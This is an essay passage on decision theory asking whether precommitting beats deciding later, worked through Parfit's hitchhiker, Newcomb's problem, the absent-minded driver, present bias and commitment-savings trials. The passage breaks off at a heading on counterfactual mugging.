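# Does precommitment beat deciding later? Dominance arguments, proofs, and the punishment of agents who commit

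## The claim that committing in advance is never worse

A commitment is a step that makes a later choice unavailable or not worth taking. A precommitment is one that an agent makes before learning the facts, or meeting the other party, that the later choice concerns. In the stock example, from the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast before the ship reaches the Sirens, so that he can hear their song and still sail past the island. In ordinary life, deposits, wedding vows and contracts also restrict later choices. The essay *Precommitments* quotes the economist Thomas Schelling on why anyone would want the right to be sued. Without that right, nobody could make a promise that a lender or business partner had reason to believe.

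Decision theory and game theory can both be used to compare a bound agent, which has committed in advance, with a free agent, which decides when the time comes. The free agent keeps its options open and can use what it learns while it waits. *Pre-Commitment*, a reference page on the discussion site LessWrong, gives several reasons to commit anyway. A credible commitment can change how other people act. A predictor, which forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast, may reward the commitment. An agent may also expect to choose badly in the moment.

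Some writers treat committing in advance as never worse than deciding later. In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, Slepnev (2012) presented it as a selling point of one family of decision theories that their followers always do what they would have precommitted to doing, even when later information makes the action look bad. A reader of the post asked for a proof that acting this way always dominates the alternatives, or that "adding a precommittment stage" always improves utility. The reply was that neither holds, because the universe could punish an agent for any behaviour, including adding a commitment stage, and so "there are no dominant strategies against all possible states of the universe". The reader agreed but asked whether the strategy might still dominate "unless you are punished specifically for doing it".

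The exchange ended without a proof. One commenter called the claim obviously true but tricky to formalise, and named believable cases where it might fail even without a punisher, an agent that makes others worse off because they committed. One was "agent simulates predictor", a puzzle about an agent that knows more than the party predicting it. LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* traces the puzzle to another of Slepnev's posts. The commenter concluded only that the strategy seems much better than its rivals, "even if it's not provably ideal".

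### Two claims in one question

The reader's question conflated two claims. Claim (a) is that an agent does best by following the policy it would have committed to. Claim (b) is that an agent does best when its problem starts with a commitment stage, an added first move where it may bind itself. Claim (a) compares ways of choosing within a single problem, while claim (b) compares two problems, one with the commitment stage and one without it.

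A policy is a plan for what to do after each thing the agent might observe. Its expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's probability. Its ex ante value is its expected utility under the beliefs the agent held before it observed anything.

Slepnev's example shows why the timing of the judgement matters. A program has to write a successor that will face a bet on the millionth digit of pi. If the digit is even, the successor loses $100 by paying up. If the digit is odd, it wins $10,000, but only if it would have paid had the digit been even. The successor can compute the digit, but the first program cannot. At even odds, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 (half of $10,000 less half of $100) and a policy of refusing is worth nothing, so the first program should write a successor that pays. Yet once the successor works out that the digit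 is even, paying only loses it $100. An updateless agent chooses the policy with the best ex ante value and follows it whatever it later observes, so it pays here even though nobody has bound it to.

If claim (a) is about ex ante value, it is true almost by definition, because no policy has a higher ex ante value than the best one. This matters less than it sounds, because ex ante value depends on the agent's starting beliefs, which may be poor. The discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* grants that updatelessness is exactly right for an agent that only wants to maximise expected value by its prior, but argues that updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments because they stay trapped in their priors and coordinate badly with one another.

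Writers also disagree about whether the successor acts rationally when it pays. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* treats the payment as something like cooperation with one's past self, a consideration from outside decision theory, and says the practical advice is the same either way. A commenter on Schmied's blog said instead that the best decision procedure to have does not always produce the rational act, much as the best moral rule can require an act that is not itself the best. The principle at stake is that a plan is rational to choose in advance if and only if it is rational to carry out step by step. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* calls this dynamic consistency, and precommitment is interesting mostly where it fails.

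### What it means to dominate

Dominance is a stronger relation than higher expected value. One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every case and better in some. Whether committing in advance dominates deciding later therefore depends on what counts as a case.

The cases may be states of the world. *Let's look for coherence theorems* uses a small game in which a player who passes gets 0 and a player who bets gets +1 or −1, depending on a hidden state. Neither move dominates. If the good state has probability 0.6, betting is the better choice, with an expected payoff of 0.2, but it still loses in the bad state.

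Game theorists usually take the cases to be opponents' strategies. In EconPort's *Dominated Strategies*, a strategy strictly dominates another if its payoff is larger whatever the other players do, and weakly dominates it if its payoff is at least as large. The cases can also be whole decision problems. People who say that a certain kind of agent "always does better" usually mean that it dominates across every decision problem it might face.

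### Parfit's hitchhiker

A thought experiment from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* shows how these senses differ. A traveller is dying in the desert, and a driver offers a lift to the city in return for $1,000, payable on arrival. In *Precommitments*, the driver can read faces and always knows when someone is lying, whereas Parfit stipulated that the traveller cannot lie. A free agent who will see no reason to pay once safe cannot promise sincerely, so the driver leaves and the traveller gets nothing. If rescue is worth $1,000,000, a bound agent gets the lift, pays, and comes out with $999,000.

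Once the traveller is in the city, refusing to pay dominates paying over states of the world, because the traveller who refuses is $1,000 richer whatever else is true. The same argument fails in the desert because the driver's decision depends on what the traveller will do, so a traveller who will refuse is left there and dies. The argument seems to work if the traveller treats the driver's decision as a fixed but unknown fact, since refusing is then $1,000 better if the driver is going to take them and no worse if he is not.

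One commenter on the essay objected that anyone who values honesty at $1,001 or more would pay without any precommitment. That is correct, so there is another kind of traveller to consider, one who hasn't precommitted but will still pay.

If the driver instead refuses anyone who has bound themselves and takes everybody else, the bound agent stays in the desert and gets nothing, while the free agent rides home and keeps the whole $1,000,000. The table compares these two drivers with three others.

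| The driver's rule | Bound to pay | Unbound, will pay | Unbound, will not pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes everyone | $999,000 | $999,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Takes no one | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Reads faces, takes only those who will pay | $999,000 | $999,000 | $0 |
| Cannot read faces, takes only those with a binding contract | $999,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Refuses anyone who has bound themselves | $0 | $999,000 | $1,000,000 |

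No column dominates another over the driver's strategies. The contract helps with a driver who cannot read faces and ruins the traveller who meets the driver in the last row, so the choice depends on how likely each driver is. Suppose half of all drivers take everyone, 20% read faces and demand payment, 10% refuse bound travellers and 20% take no one. Binding is then worth 70% of $999,000, or $699,300, and staying free without paying is worth 60% of $1,000,000, or $600,000. If the drivers who refuse bound travellers rise to 20%, at the expense of those who take no one, staying free is worth $700,000 and becomes the better choice. In general, binding beats staying free and refusing to pay when 999 times the chance of a driver who demands payment or a contract exceeds the sum of 1,000 times the chance of one who penalises binding and the chance of one who takes everyone. Because the $1,000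 fare is so small compared with the $1,000,000 at stake, the choice depends mostly on whether the traveller is likelier to meet a driver who requires a commitment or one who punishes it.

### What the reversed case refutes

The driver who refuses bound travellers is a counterexample to the claim that binding is never worse. Claim (b), which is about having a commitment stage, still holds as long as the traveller knows the driver's rule, may decline to bind, and loses nothing by having had the chance. To refute claim (b), the driver would have to refuse anyone who had been through a commitment stage, even without binding, which is roughly the universe that the reply on LessWrong described. Claim (a) also holds, because the best policy against this driver is to sign nothing and pay nothing, and a traveller can follow it without a binding step. Claim (a) would fail only if the driver penalised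 that way of reasoning.

A commitment stage can do harm even when nobody penalises it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives a two-stage case. After a predictor forecasts A or B, an agent picks A or B, or lets a coin pick. It receives $100 if the forecast was A and nothing if it was B. The agent then bets on whether the forecast was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. An agent that takes the stages one at a time should arguably pick A and bet that the forecast was right, which yields $125 if the forecast was A.

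Suppose the agent must instead settle on a whole plan in advance, and treats the forecast as already fixed. It cannot settle on the $125 plan, because once it is sure of a forecast of A, picking B and betting on an error would pay $175. If it switches to that plan, it expects a forecast of B, and some other plan looks better again. The only stable plan is to toss the coin and bet on an error. That pays $125 or $25 depending on the forecast, an average of $75 if the two forecasts are equally likely, so the agent ends up with less money despite having more control over its future. This result depends on a contested way of reasoning. An agent that judged each plan together with the forecast likely to accompany it would choose the $125 plan, and would not lose money by having more control.

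Dominance is even less likely when we compare dispositions across decision problems. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only for agents it expects to take that box alone and leave a visible $1,000 behind. Schwarz describes a variant, Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon fills the closed box only for agents who would take both boxes in the original problem. The disposition that does better in one problem therefore does worse in the other. Schwarz argues that without more information about the world, we cannot say which disposition does better overall.

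A comment on *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* sets aside some examples of this type. It argues that the theories are built for situations in which the world responds to what an agent would do, whatever its reasons, and that even a rule such as "always jump off the nearest cliff" can win if the circumstances are contrived enough. This is another form of the questioner's exception, "unless you are punished specifically for doing it." The restriction is reasonable but needs careful wording, because the demon in Newcomb's Revenge does respond to what the agent would do, though in a different problem from the one the agent is facing.

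### When the driver is also a player

So far the driver has followed a fixed rule. If he has aims of his own, the situation is a game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* describes a game by its players, their options, and a utility function for each player representing their preferences over the outcomes. A player's best reply is the option that gives them the most utility, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

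Suppose the trip costs the driver $100 and he cannot tell from the traveller's face whether he will pay. If the traveller is going to refuse payment, the driver's best reply is to drive off. If the driver is going to drive off, the traveller gains nothing by planning to pay. Those two strategies therefore form a Nash equilibrium, but both people would do better with a paid trip, which would leave the driver $900 ahead and the traveller alive. The paid trip is not an equilibrium, because the traveller could do better by keeping the money. A contract removes that option, so the driver's best reply is then to stop.

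An agent can also commit to a mixed strategy, which means choosing among actions with fixed probabilities. A traveller bound to pay the $1,000 with a probability of 11% offers the driver $110 on average for a ride that costs the driver $100. A driver who could check the probability and cared only about his average profit would accept.

Nash equilibrium treats the players' choices as independent. Fourny (2017) instead assumes that players predict each other perfectly, so if one had decided differently, the other would have predicted differently. The face-reading driver predicts the traveller in this way, so a traveller who will pay can get home without a contract, even though no Nash equilibrium of the game above includes the lift.

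### Checks to make, in order

A given commitment can pass one of these checks and fail the next, so it is worth taking them in sequence.

1. Does anyone react to the commitment? If nobody does, its only effect is on the agent's own later conduct. It may prevent a bad choice, and it gives up whatever the agent would have learned by waiting.
2. Does anyone predict the agent? A good enough predictor responds to what the agent will actually do, and a reliable disposition may then serve as well as a contract. Someone who cannot predict has to be shown the contract.
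3. Does anyone penalise committing itself? The comparison to make is between the chance of meeting such a punisher and the chance of meeting someone who insists on a commitment, each weighted by what is at stake.
4. How will an opponent respond? The agent should work out the opponent's best reply to the commitment, which may differ from the reply it was hoping for.
5. Can the opponent commit too? A driver who has already bound himself to accept no fare below $500,000 leaves the traveller to choose between half the value of the rescue and nothing, and a traveller who has already sworn to pay no more than $1,000 stays in the desert.

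## Deciding alone: what a commitment gains and costs when no one reacts to it

When nobody reacts to a commitment or predicts it, an agent with stable preferences, a good memory and sound reasoning about evidence never gains by binding itself. The proof takes only a few lines. Binding can help an agent that lacks one of these traits.

### The basic inequality

Suppose an agent will observe something and then act. The ex ante value of a policy is then

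V(policy) = Σ P(o) × U(a, o).

The sum runs over the possible observations o, where P(o) is the probability of o, a is the action the policy prescribes after o, and U(a, o) is the expected utility of that action given o. Let V* be the value of the best policy. A commitment rules out some policies, and removing options cannot raise the maximum, so no agent that commits gets more than V*. An agent that commits to the best policy gets exactly V*.

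The free agent gets V* as well. What it does after one observation affects only one term of the sum. By taking the best action each time, it makes every term as large as possible, and therefore the total too. So

V(bound) ≤ V* = V(free).

If the problem has several stages, the agent can solve the last choice first and work backwards. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) give the general result, which they describe as well known, in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. If an agent has perfect recall, meaning that it remembers everything it has observed and done, a strategy is optimal if and only if it is time consistent. A strategy is time consistent if the agent never reaches a point where a different strategy for the rest of the problem has a higher expected payoff. So it makes no difference whether such an agent decides early or late.

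The argument works only if the agent values outcomes the same way when it acts as when it planned. The agent must also remember what it has seen and update by conditionalising, which means replacing each probability with the probability given the new evidence. P(o) must be the same whichever policy the agent follows, and this can fail when there is a predictor. Finally, a best policy must exist.

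Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, reaches a similar list by asking when a decision rule should recommend itself to someone about to adopt it. He sets aside agents who expect to reason from faulty beliefs, agents whose values will change, and agents who expect to break the rule. His example of the last is an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere at a bar but expects to drink if she goes. The best plan is to go and stay sober, but since she does not expect to follow it, she should stay home unless something can stop her from drinking.

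Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* describes a suspicion that commitment is always either redundant, because the agent will prefer the option anyway, or irrational, because the agent will prefer something else. Under the assumptions above, the suspicion is correct, and a commitment that involves any fee or trouble leaves the agent worse off.

### What an unconditional commitment loses

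Many commitments fix one action regardless of what the agent later learns, and these can yield much less than V*. Suppose there are two equally likely states, each with a matching action that yields 100 in that state and 0 in the other. An agent bound to one of the actions gets 50 on average, while an agent that waits for a reliable signal of the state gets 100.

The statistician I. J. Good proved the general result in 1967, and Torsell (2024) goes through the proof in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. An agent can make a free observation before choosing among several acts. For each act a and each possible result k, let f(a, k) be the part of the act's expected utility that comes from the cases in which k occurs. An agent that chooses after the observation takes the act with the highest f(a, k) for each result k, and the sum of these values is the left side below. An agent that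 chooses beforehand has to take the single act with the highest total, which is the right side.

Σₖ maxₐ f(a, k) ≥ maxₐ Σₖ f(a, k)

The left side can never be smaller than the right, because an agent that chooses after seeing the signal can still pick the same act every time. In the example, each action contributes 50 when the signal matches it and 0 when it doesn't, so the left side is 50 + 50 = 100 and the right side is 50 + 0 = 50.

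The two sides are equal when one act is best whatever the result. Suppose the first state has a probability of 90% and the signal is right 80% of the time. Even if the signal points to the second state, the first still has a probability of about 69%. The agent would ignore the signal, so waiting and binding are both worth 90. How much an agent loses by committing unconditionally therefore depends on which foreseeable news would change its mind, how likely that news is, and how much better the other action would then be.

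Good's theorem concerns expected utility, so it doesn't establish that waiting dominates binding over states of the world. With equally likely states and a signal that is right three times in four, waiting has an expected value of 75 and binding 50. But one time in four the signal misleads the agent, who would have done better by binding to the right action. Over many choices such accidents should matter less. Torsell points to a 1931 paper by the logician Janina Hosiasson, who compared better- and worse-informed bettors over a series of bets. If their probabilities match the actual frequencies of events, the better-informed bettor's realised gains are at least as large. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had proved a result like Good's in a note he never published, and the statistician Leonard Savage published his own proof in 1954.

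The observation also has to be free. If the signal that is right three times in four costs 30, buying it leaves the agent with 45, less than the 50 it would get by acting at once. The agent still has no reason to bind itself, because it can decline to buy the signal.

A conditional commitment avoids the loss. An agent that binds itself to match whatever signal arrives gets 100, the same as an agent that waits. It does as well as waiting only if the agent has listed the relevant signals and actions in advance, and the agent cannot list an option it has not yet thought of.

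### Preferences that shift

The best-known case for committing when no one else reacts involves an agent whose preferences will change between planning and acting. Economists often model this with present bias, an extra discount on all later payoffs. In the standard version, the agent multiplies those payoffs by a factor β below 1, on top of any ordinary discount δ for each period of delay. Ivanov (2023), in *Dynamic Inconsistency, Commitment, and Welfare in Strategic Settings*, credits Laibson (1997) and O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) with popularising this version.

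Suppose β is one half and there is no other discount. Tomorrow the agent can do a task that takes effort with a disutility of 6 and brings a reward with a utility of 10 the day after. Today both are in the future, so the agent halves both, values the task at 5 − 3 = 2, and plans to do it. Tomorrow the effort is immediate and only the reward is halved, so the agent values the task at 5 − 6 = −1 and refuses. With the same reward, this reversal happens whenever the disutility of the effort is between 5 and 10.

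The reversal requires a discount rate that is steeper for the near future than for the distant future, and Andreou reports evidence that people usually discount this way. An agent that instead halved payoffs again for each further day would value the task today at 2.5 − 3 = −0.5, so it would never plan to do it.

Binding prevents the reversal but brings back the loss from ignoring information. Suppose the cost rises from 6 to 14 with probability q, and the agent learns the cost only when the task is due. When planning, the agent halves all later amounts, so the halving doesn't affect the comparison. If bound to do the task, the agent gains 4 when the cost is 6 and loses 4 when it is 14, for an average of 4 − 8q. If free, it refuses in both cases and gets 0. Binding is therefore better only if q is below one half.

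A commitment can also take the form of a penalty for refusing, so the agent can still refuse. The table compares several arrangements in which any penalty is due at the moment of refusal.

| Arrangement | Result if the cost is 6 | Result if the cost is 14 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Refuses: 0 | Refuses: 0 | 0 |
| Bound to do the task | Does it: 4 | Does it: −4 | 4 − 8q |
| Bound to do it only if the cost is 6 | Does it: 4 | Refuses: 0 | 4 − 4q |
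| Penalty of 2 for refusing | Does it: 4 | Refuses and pays: −2 | 4 − 6q |
| Penalty of 0.5 for refusing | Refuses and pays: −0.5 | Refuses and pays: −0.5 | −0.5 |

The conditional commitment is the best of these, but someone must be able to verify how hard the task is. A penalty of 2 needs no verification and is worth having as long as q is below two thirds. When the moment comes, the agent would rather do the easy task (−1) than pay (−2), and would rather pay than do the hard one (−9). The penalty of 0.5 is worse than no commitment because it is too small to change what the agent does, so the agent still refuses the task and loses the money as well. An agent that underestimates its own present bias can easily choose such a penalty, since it expects a small push to be enough.

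All these averages measure outcomes by the agent's preferences at the planning stage. Ivanov argues that when someone would commit on Monday to eating an apple on Tuesday, but would choose cake if deciding on Tuesday, respecting the person's choices does not settle which choice is better. On this view, the averages show only that the agent gets what it wanted when planning. That still gives the planner a reason to commit, but an outsider should hesitate before calling the result a gain.

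The ambiguity shrinks when the choice recurs. Andreou describes saving for retirement as a Prisoner's Dilemma among one person's successive selves. Each self prefers that the others do the saving, but all of them prefer everyone saving a little to nobody saving. The task above has the same structure if it recurs at a cost of 6. The self who must act today loses 1 by doing it, but values each later performance at 2. If even one more occasion remains, today's self prefers doing the task both times (worth 1) to never doing it (worth 0). It would most like to skip today and bind its successors, so the plan tends to collapse without a commitment. Every self except the last would support a commitment that covers the whole run.

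If no commitment is available, one answer is for the agent to pick the best plan that its later selves will actually carry out. This is the economist Robert Strotz's 1956 approach as Piccione and Rubinstein describe it, which treats the person at each decision point as a separate player who cannot control the later ones. Andreou considers a second answer, resoluteness, which is a willingness to stick to a plan even when it conflicts with current preferences. If a rational agent can be resolute, giving something up to remove options is a needlessly roundabout way to get the same result. Andreou also notes that suitable commitment devices may be hard to find or set up, so someone who seriously wants to stop procrastinating may procrastinate about arranging one.

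### Imperfect memory

An agent with constant preferences can still do worse by deciding later if it will know less by then. In the earlier example with two equally likely states, the agent learned something by waiting. If it instead sees the state now but will forget it before acting, the advice is reversed, because it gets 100 by fixing its action now and only 50 by guessing later. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, describe a similar case in which an officer in the field may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery but can still send an order about whether to open fire. Likewise, a person may forget a detailed report but remember its conclusion.

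The driver in that title is a harder case. He sits in a bar planning the drive home. If he leaves the motorway at the first exit, he ends up in a disastrous area, worth 0. The second exit takes him home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The two exits look the same, and when he reaches one, he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

He cannot plan to pass the first exit and take the second, because he cannot tell them apart. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He does better by randomising. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he reaches home with probability p(1 − p) and the motel with probability p², so his expected payoff is

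4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

When he gets to an exit, he might reasonably put the chance that it is the first at 3/5, since under this plan he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three. Suppose he now reconsiders p, assuming that whatever he chooses will also apply at any later exit. Piccione and Rubinstein work out the best p for any such belief, and for a belief of 3/5 it is 1/3. His preferences are the same and he has learned nothing unexpected, yet he wants to continue half as often as he planned. If he acted on this at every exit, his expected payoff as judged from the bar would fall from 4/3 to 1.

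Changing p also changes how often he reaches the second exit, and so what he should believe. The only policy he would keep after reconsidering it this way is to continue with probability 4/9, which has an expected payoff of 32/27, or about 1.19. Binding himself to the original plan would raise this driver's expected payoff by about 0.15.

Many game theorists reject the driver's reasoning. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that he faces different considerations at the bar and on the road but deny that there is any inconsistency. On their approach, a driver at one exit controls only what he does there and should take his behaviour at the other as given. Suppose he expects to follow the plan at the other exit. Exiting now is worth 0 if this is the first exit and 4 if it is the second, for an expected value of 8/5. Continuing is worth 2 if this is the first exit and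 1 if it is the second, which also has an expected value of 8/5. He therefore has no reason to depart from the plan, and binding himself to it would gain him nothing.

Piccione and Rubinstein prove that the best plan always passes this narrower test, and *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) uses the same result in a model of bargaining with a forgetful party. But a poor plan can pass too. For example, an agent might pick left or right twice, forgetting its first pick before making the second. It gets 2 for choosing right both times, 1 for choosing left both times and 0 for a mismatch. If it expects to choose left the second time, it does better to choose left the first time, and if it believes it chose left the first time, it does better to choose left again. It can therefore end up with 1 when 2 was available, which fixing both choices at the start would prevent. *Solution Concepts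 in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) has an example in which taking the best action at each point yields a total of 2, while the best plan made in advance is worth just under 2.5. No decision point comes up twice in that example, so the loss does not depend on the driver's kind of forgetting.

In their reply to critics, Piccione and Rubinstein counted several approaches that lead back to the original plan and one that leads to continuing with probability 4/9, and said they were still confused about how to resolve the paradox. In a blog post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Wei Dai asks why the driver shouldn't just remember the plan, or work it out again at each exit, and carry it out. An updateless agent does this without binding itself. One commenter on the post attributes the temptation to deviate to double counting. A driver who averages his prospects over every exit he might be at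 counts a trip past both exits twice, although he receives its payoff only once.

In practice, the dispute matters less than the size of the stakes. The best plan has an expected payoff of 4/3, and reconsidering it badly lowers that by a few tenths at most. Piccione and Rubinstein rule out external memory aids, but if the driver could mark the dashboard when he passed the first exit, he would get home every time and receive 4. An agent that expects to forget should look for a way to keep a record before trying to bind itself.

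### Choices without end

The basic inequality also assumes that a best policy exists, and the usual way of finding it starts from the last choice. An infinite sequence of choices may have no best policy and no last choice. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003) describes a case in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one after another, faster and faster, so that the offers end after a finite time. She may keep any finite number of pieces, but if she takes infinitely many, she has to leave the Garden of Eden.

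Meacham values the first piece at 1/2, the second at 1/4, the third at 1/8 and so on, and expulsion at −10. Suppose Eve is sure that taking one piece has no influence on her other choices. Then taking each piece dominates refusing it, because taking it is better whatever she does about the others. If she takes finitely many others, she gets a little more apple without being expelled. If she takes infinitely many others, she is expelled anyway and may as well have the extra piece. So she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, whereas refusing every piece would have left her with 0.

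If Eve can bind herself at the start to taking only the first ten pieces, she gets about 0.999. Committing to one more piece would always be slightly better, so she has no best commitment, but almost any finite one saves her. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that binding can be indispensable even to someone who is always rational and whose values never change. In their view, an Eve who can't bind herself and loses everything has made no mistake, and her inability to bind herself is all that harms her. Resolving to stop after a million pieces wouldn't help, because when the next piece arrived she would again do better to take it.

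Meacham disputes the excuse, arguing that a version of the story in which Eve can bind herself is a different decision problem, and that doing well in it does not make up for doing badly in the original. Some decision rules avoid the disaster without any binding. One of them is very close to updatelessness, and it permits Eve to stop after some finite number of pieces. The disagreement is about whether an agent can rationally refuse something because refusing is part of a good plan, even though accepting would make it better off given everything else it will do.

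Bartha, Barker and Hájek, in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, trace such puzzles to a jump in value at infinity. The value of taking the first n pieces approaches 1 as n grows, but the value of taking all of them is −9. They point out that the agents in these cases are vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that each look good but together guarantee a loss, even though their preferences have no obvious defect.

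These cases offer little guidance for ordinary decisions. If Satan had only a thousand pieces and expelled Eve for taking all of them, she would refuse the last one and lose almost nothing, without binding herself. The binding also has to be close to perfect. In a footnote, Arntzenius and colleagues credit the philosopher Jamie Dreier with the point that if Eve still has even a one-in-ten-million independent chance of taking each later piece, she is practically certain to take infinitely many.

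### What people do with commitment contracts

The basic inequality is a theorem about agents that meet certain conditions, so no field trial can test it. If people gain from a commitment, that shows only that they fail at least one of the conditions. If they gain nothing, they may meet the conditions, or the contract may have been a bad one. Trials can still measure whether people want to bind themselves, whether they then behave differently, and how often they choose a contract that hurts them.

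For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with a bank in the Philippines that offered a randomly chosen group of clients a savings account that locked their money until they reached a date or balance they had chosen. About 28% accepted. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more in the group that received the offer than in the control group. The kind of agent the inequality describes would have no use for such an account, since it could leave its money alone without a lock. But some savers may have wanted protection from relatives who would ask for the money. In that case, other people were reacting to the commitment, and the theorem does not apply.

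Locking up savings also has risks. In *When Commitment Fails*, a World Bank blog post, Hofmann warns that savers who choose a target balance may have their first deposits tied up indefinitely. This can happen if they stop paying in before reaching the target. With a target date, they at least get the money back eventually.

In a second Philippine trial, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, offered smokers a contract with a harsher penalty. Smokers who signed paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test. They got the money back if they passed and forfeited it to charity if they failed. Only 11% of those offered the contract signed it. Smokers who were offered it were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those in the control group, and the difference persisted in surprise tests at twelve months.

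If the offer affected only the people who signed, a difference of 3 percentage points across the whole group means about 27 points among the signers, which is a large effect for a programme to help people stop smoking. Roughly 27 of every hundred signers would then have quit because of the contract, but Hofmann points out that 66% of signers failed to quit and lost their savings. Whether the contract was worth signing depends on how much a person values quitting compared with the deposit, and on how well they can judge beforehand which of these groups they will be in.

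Anett John, who earlier published as Hofmann, studied that last problem directly in *When Commitment Fails* (2018). John offered a randomly chosen group of people on low incomes an account with regular instalments, and each client chose a savings plan and the penalty for defaulting on it. According to a summary of the same title by Innovations for Poverty Action, the research organisation that ran the study, the research covered 913 households in the Philippines between 2011 and 2013. Average bank savings rose substantially, but 55% of the clients defaulted and lost money.

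John suggests that the penalties may have been too small to overcome the clients' self-control problems. If so, the clients were like the agent with the penalty of 0.5, who pays it and still doesn't do the task. In that example, a penalty just above 1 gets the task done and is worth 4 to the planner when the cost is 6, while a penalty just below 1 achieves nothing and leaves the agent nearly 1 worse off. People who are unsure how strong their future temptation will be therefore have reason to choose either a penalty well above the smallest they think would work or none at all. A larger penalty does more harm if circumstances change and defaulting becomes sensible, so the chance of that should limit its size.

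The rise in average savings hides this division between savers who kept to their plans and savers who paid for nothing. Even for people who succeeded, the trials measure money in the bank and nicotine in urine, not ex ante value. A client who met every instalment may have gone without something more important in a bad month. To count that as a loss, a researcher would need to know what the client, on the day of signing, would have wanted in each circumstance.

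## Being predicted: commitments that pay because someone foresees them

The proof that a free agent does as well as a bound one assumed that the agent's policy does not affect the probability of any observation, and that the payoff after one observation does not depend on what the agent would have done after another. Both assumptions can fail when someone predicts the agent, and commitment can then greatly benefit even an agent with stable preferences and a perfect memory.

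### Newcomb's problem

*What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) credits Robert Nozick with introducing Newcomb's problem to philosophers in 1969. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box if it forecasts that the agent will take only that box (one-boxing), and otherwise leaves it empty. The agent then chooses between taking only the opaque box and also taking a transparent box that holds $1,000 (two-boxing).

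Suppose the forecast is right with probability p, whichever choice the agent makes. The average winnings are then

one-boxing: 1,000,000p

two-boxing: 1,000,000(1 − p) + 1,000.

One-boxing and two-boxing have the same expected payoff when the predictor's accuracy is p = 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss. The break-even accuracy equals one half plus half the ratio of the small prize to the large one. At 60% accuracy, one-boxers average $600,000 and two-boxers $401,000. At 99%, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000.

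Decision theorists disagree about whether these averages should guide someone already standing in front of the boxes. Under evidential decision theory, an agent judges an act by how well it would expect to do if it learned that it had performed the act, so it uses the averages and one-boxes. Under causal decision theory, an agent counts only what the act causes. The opaque box is already full or empty, and if q is the probability that it is full, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000q and two-boxing 1,000,000q + 1,000. Two-boxing therefore dominates over states of the world, and the causal agent takes both boxes.

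### Binding before the forecast and after it

If the causal agent can bind itself to one-box before the predictor studies it, the binding helps to cause the forecast. At 99% accuracy the agent expects $990,000 if bound and $11,000 if free, so it would pay up to $979,000 to be bound. Once the predictor has made its forecast, being bound would cost the agent $1,000. The agent has the same preferences as before and has learned nothing about the box, but the binding can no longer affect what is in it.

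Even an early commitment gains nothing if it doesn't affect the prediction. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill imagines a predictor that goes by nationality, because Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. An English agent that binds itself to one-box would still find the opaque box empty, and would also give up the $1,000.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) shows the same dependence on timing in a Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent is about to be copied and will then play against its copy. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Before the copying, a causal agent would accept an offer to bind itself to cooperate, because the copy would inherit the binding and both would get 2. After the copying, it would turn down the same offer because it treats the copy's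 choice as independent of its own, even though the copy is identical and will respond to the offer in the same way.

In general, a causal agent that can rewrite itself will adopt the behavior that has the best causal consequences from that moment on. It will then do well in predictive problems that begin later, but as badly as before in those that have already begun. Soares and Fallenstein describe how a blackmailer could exploit this. He has copied a trading program's original code and can release a virus that costs each side $150 million unless the program pays him $100 million. He will release it only if he becomes confident that the program will pay. The program can rewrite itself after he copies the code but before he decides whether to release the virus.

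A causal agent wouldn't use this chance to bind itself to refuse. It reasons that the blackmailer's forecast depends on the old code, so it can no longer influence that forecast, and if the virus is coming anyway, a binding refusal raises its loss from $100 million to $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that an agent certain of being blackmailed would pay $49 million to avoid being bound. People are less exposed to this problem because, as a footnote to *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* points out, hardly anyone has had a predictor study their earlier self closely enough for it to matter.

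Evidential agents also have reasons to bind themselves. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, an evidential agent that sees the million knows it is there and takes both boxes. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) calculates the expected payoffs when the predictor is 99% accurate. A causal or evidential agent expects $11,000 if it stays free to choose, and $990,010 if it first binds itself to take only the large box whenever it sees the million. The second figure includes the one time in a hundred when the agent finds the large box empty and takes the $1,000.

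### Counterfactual mugging

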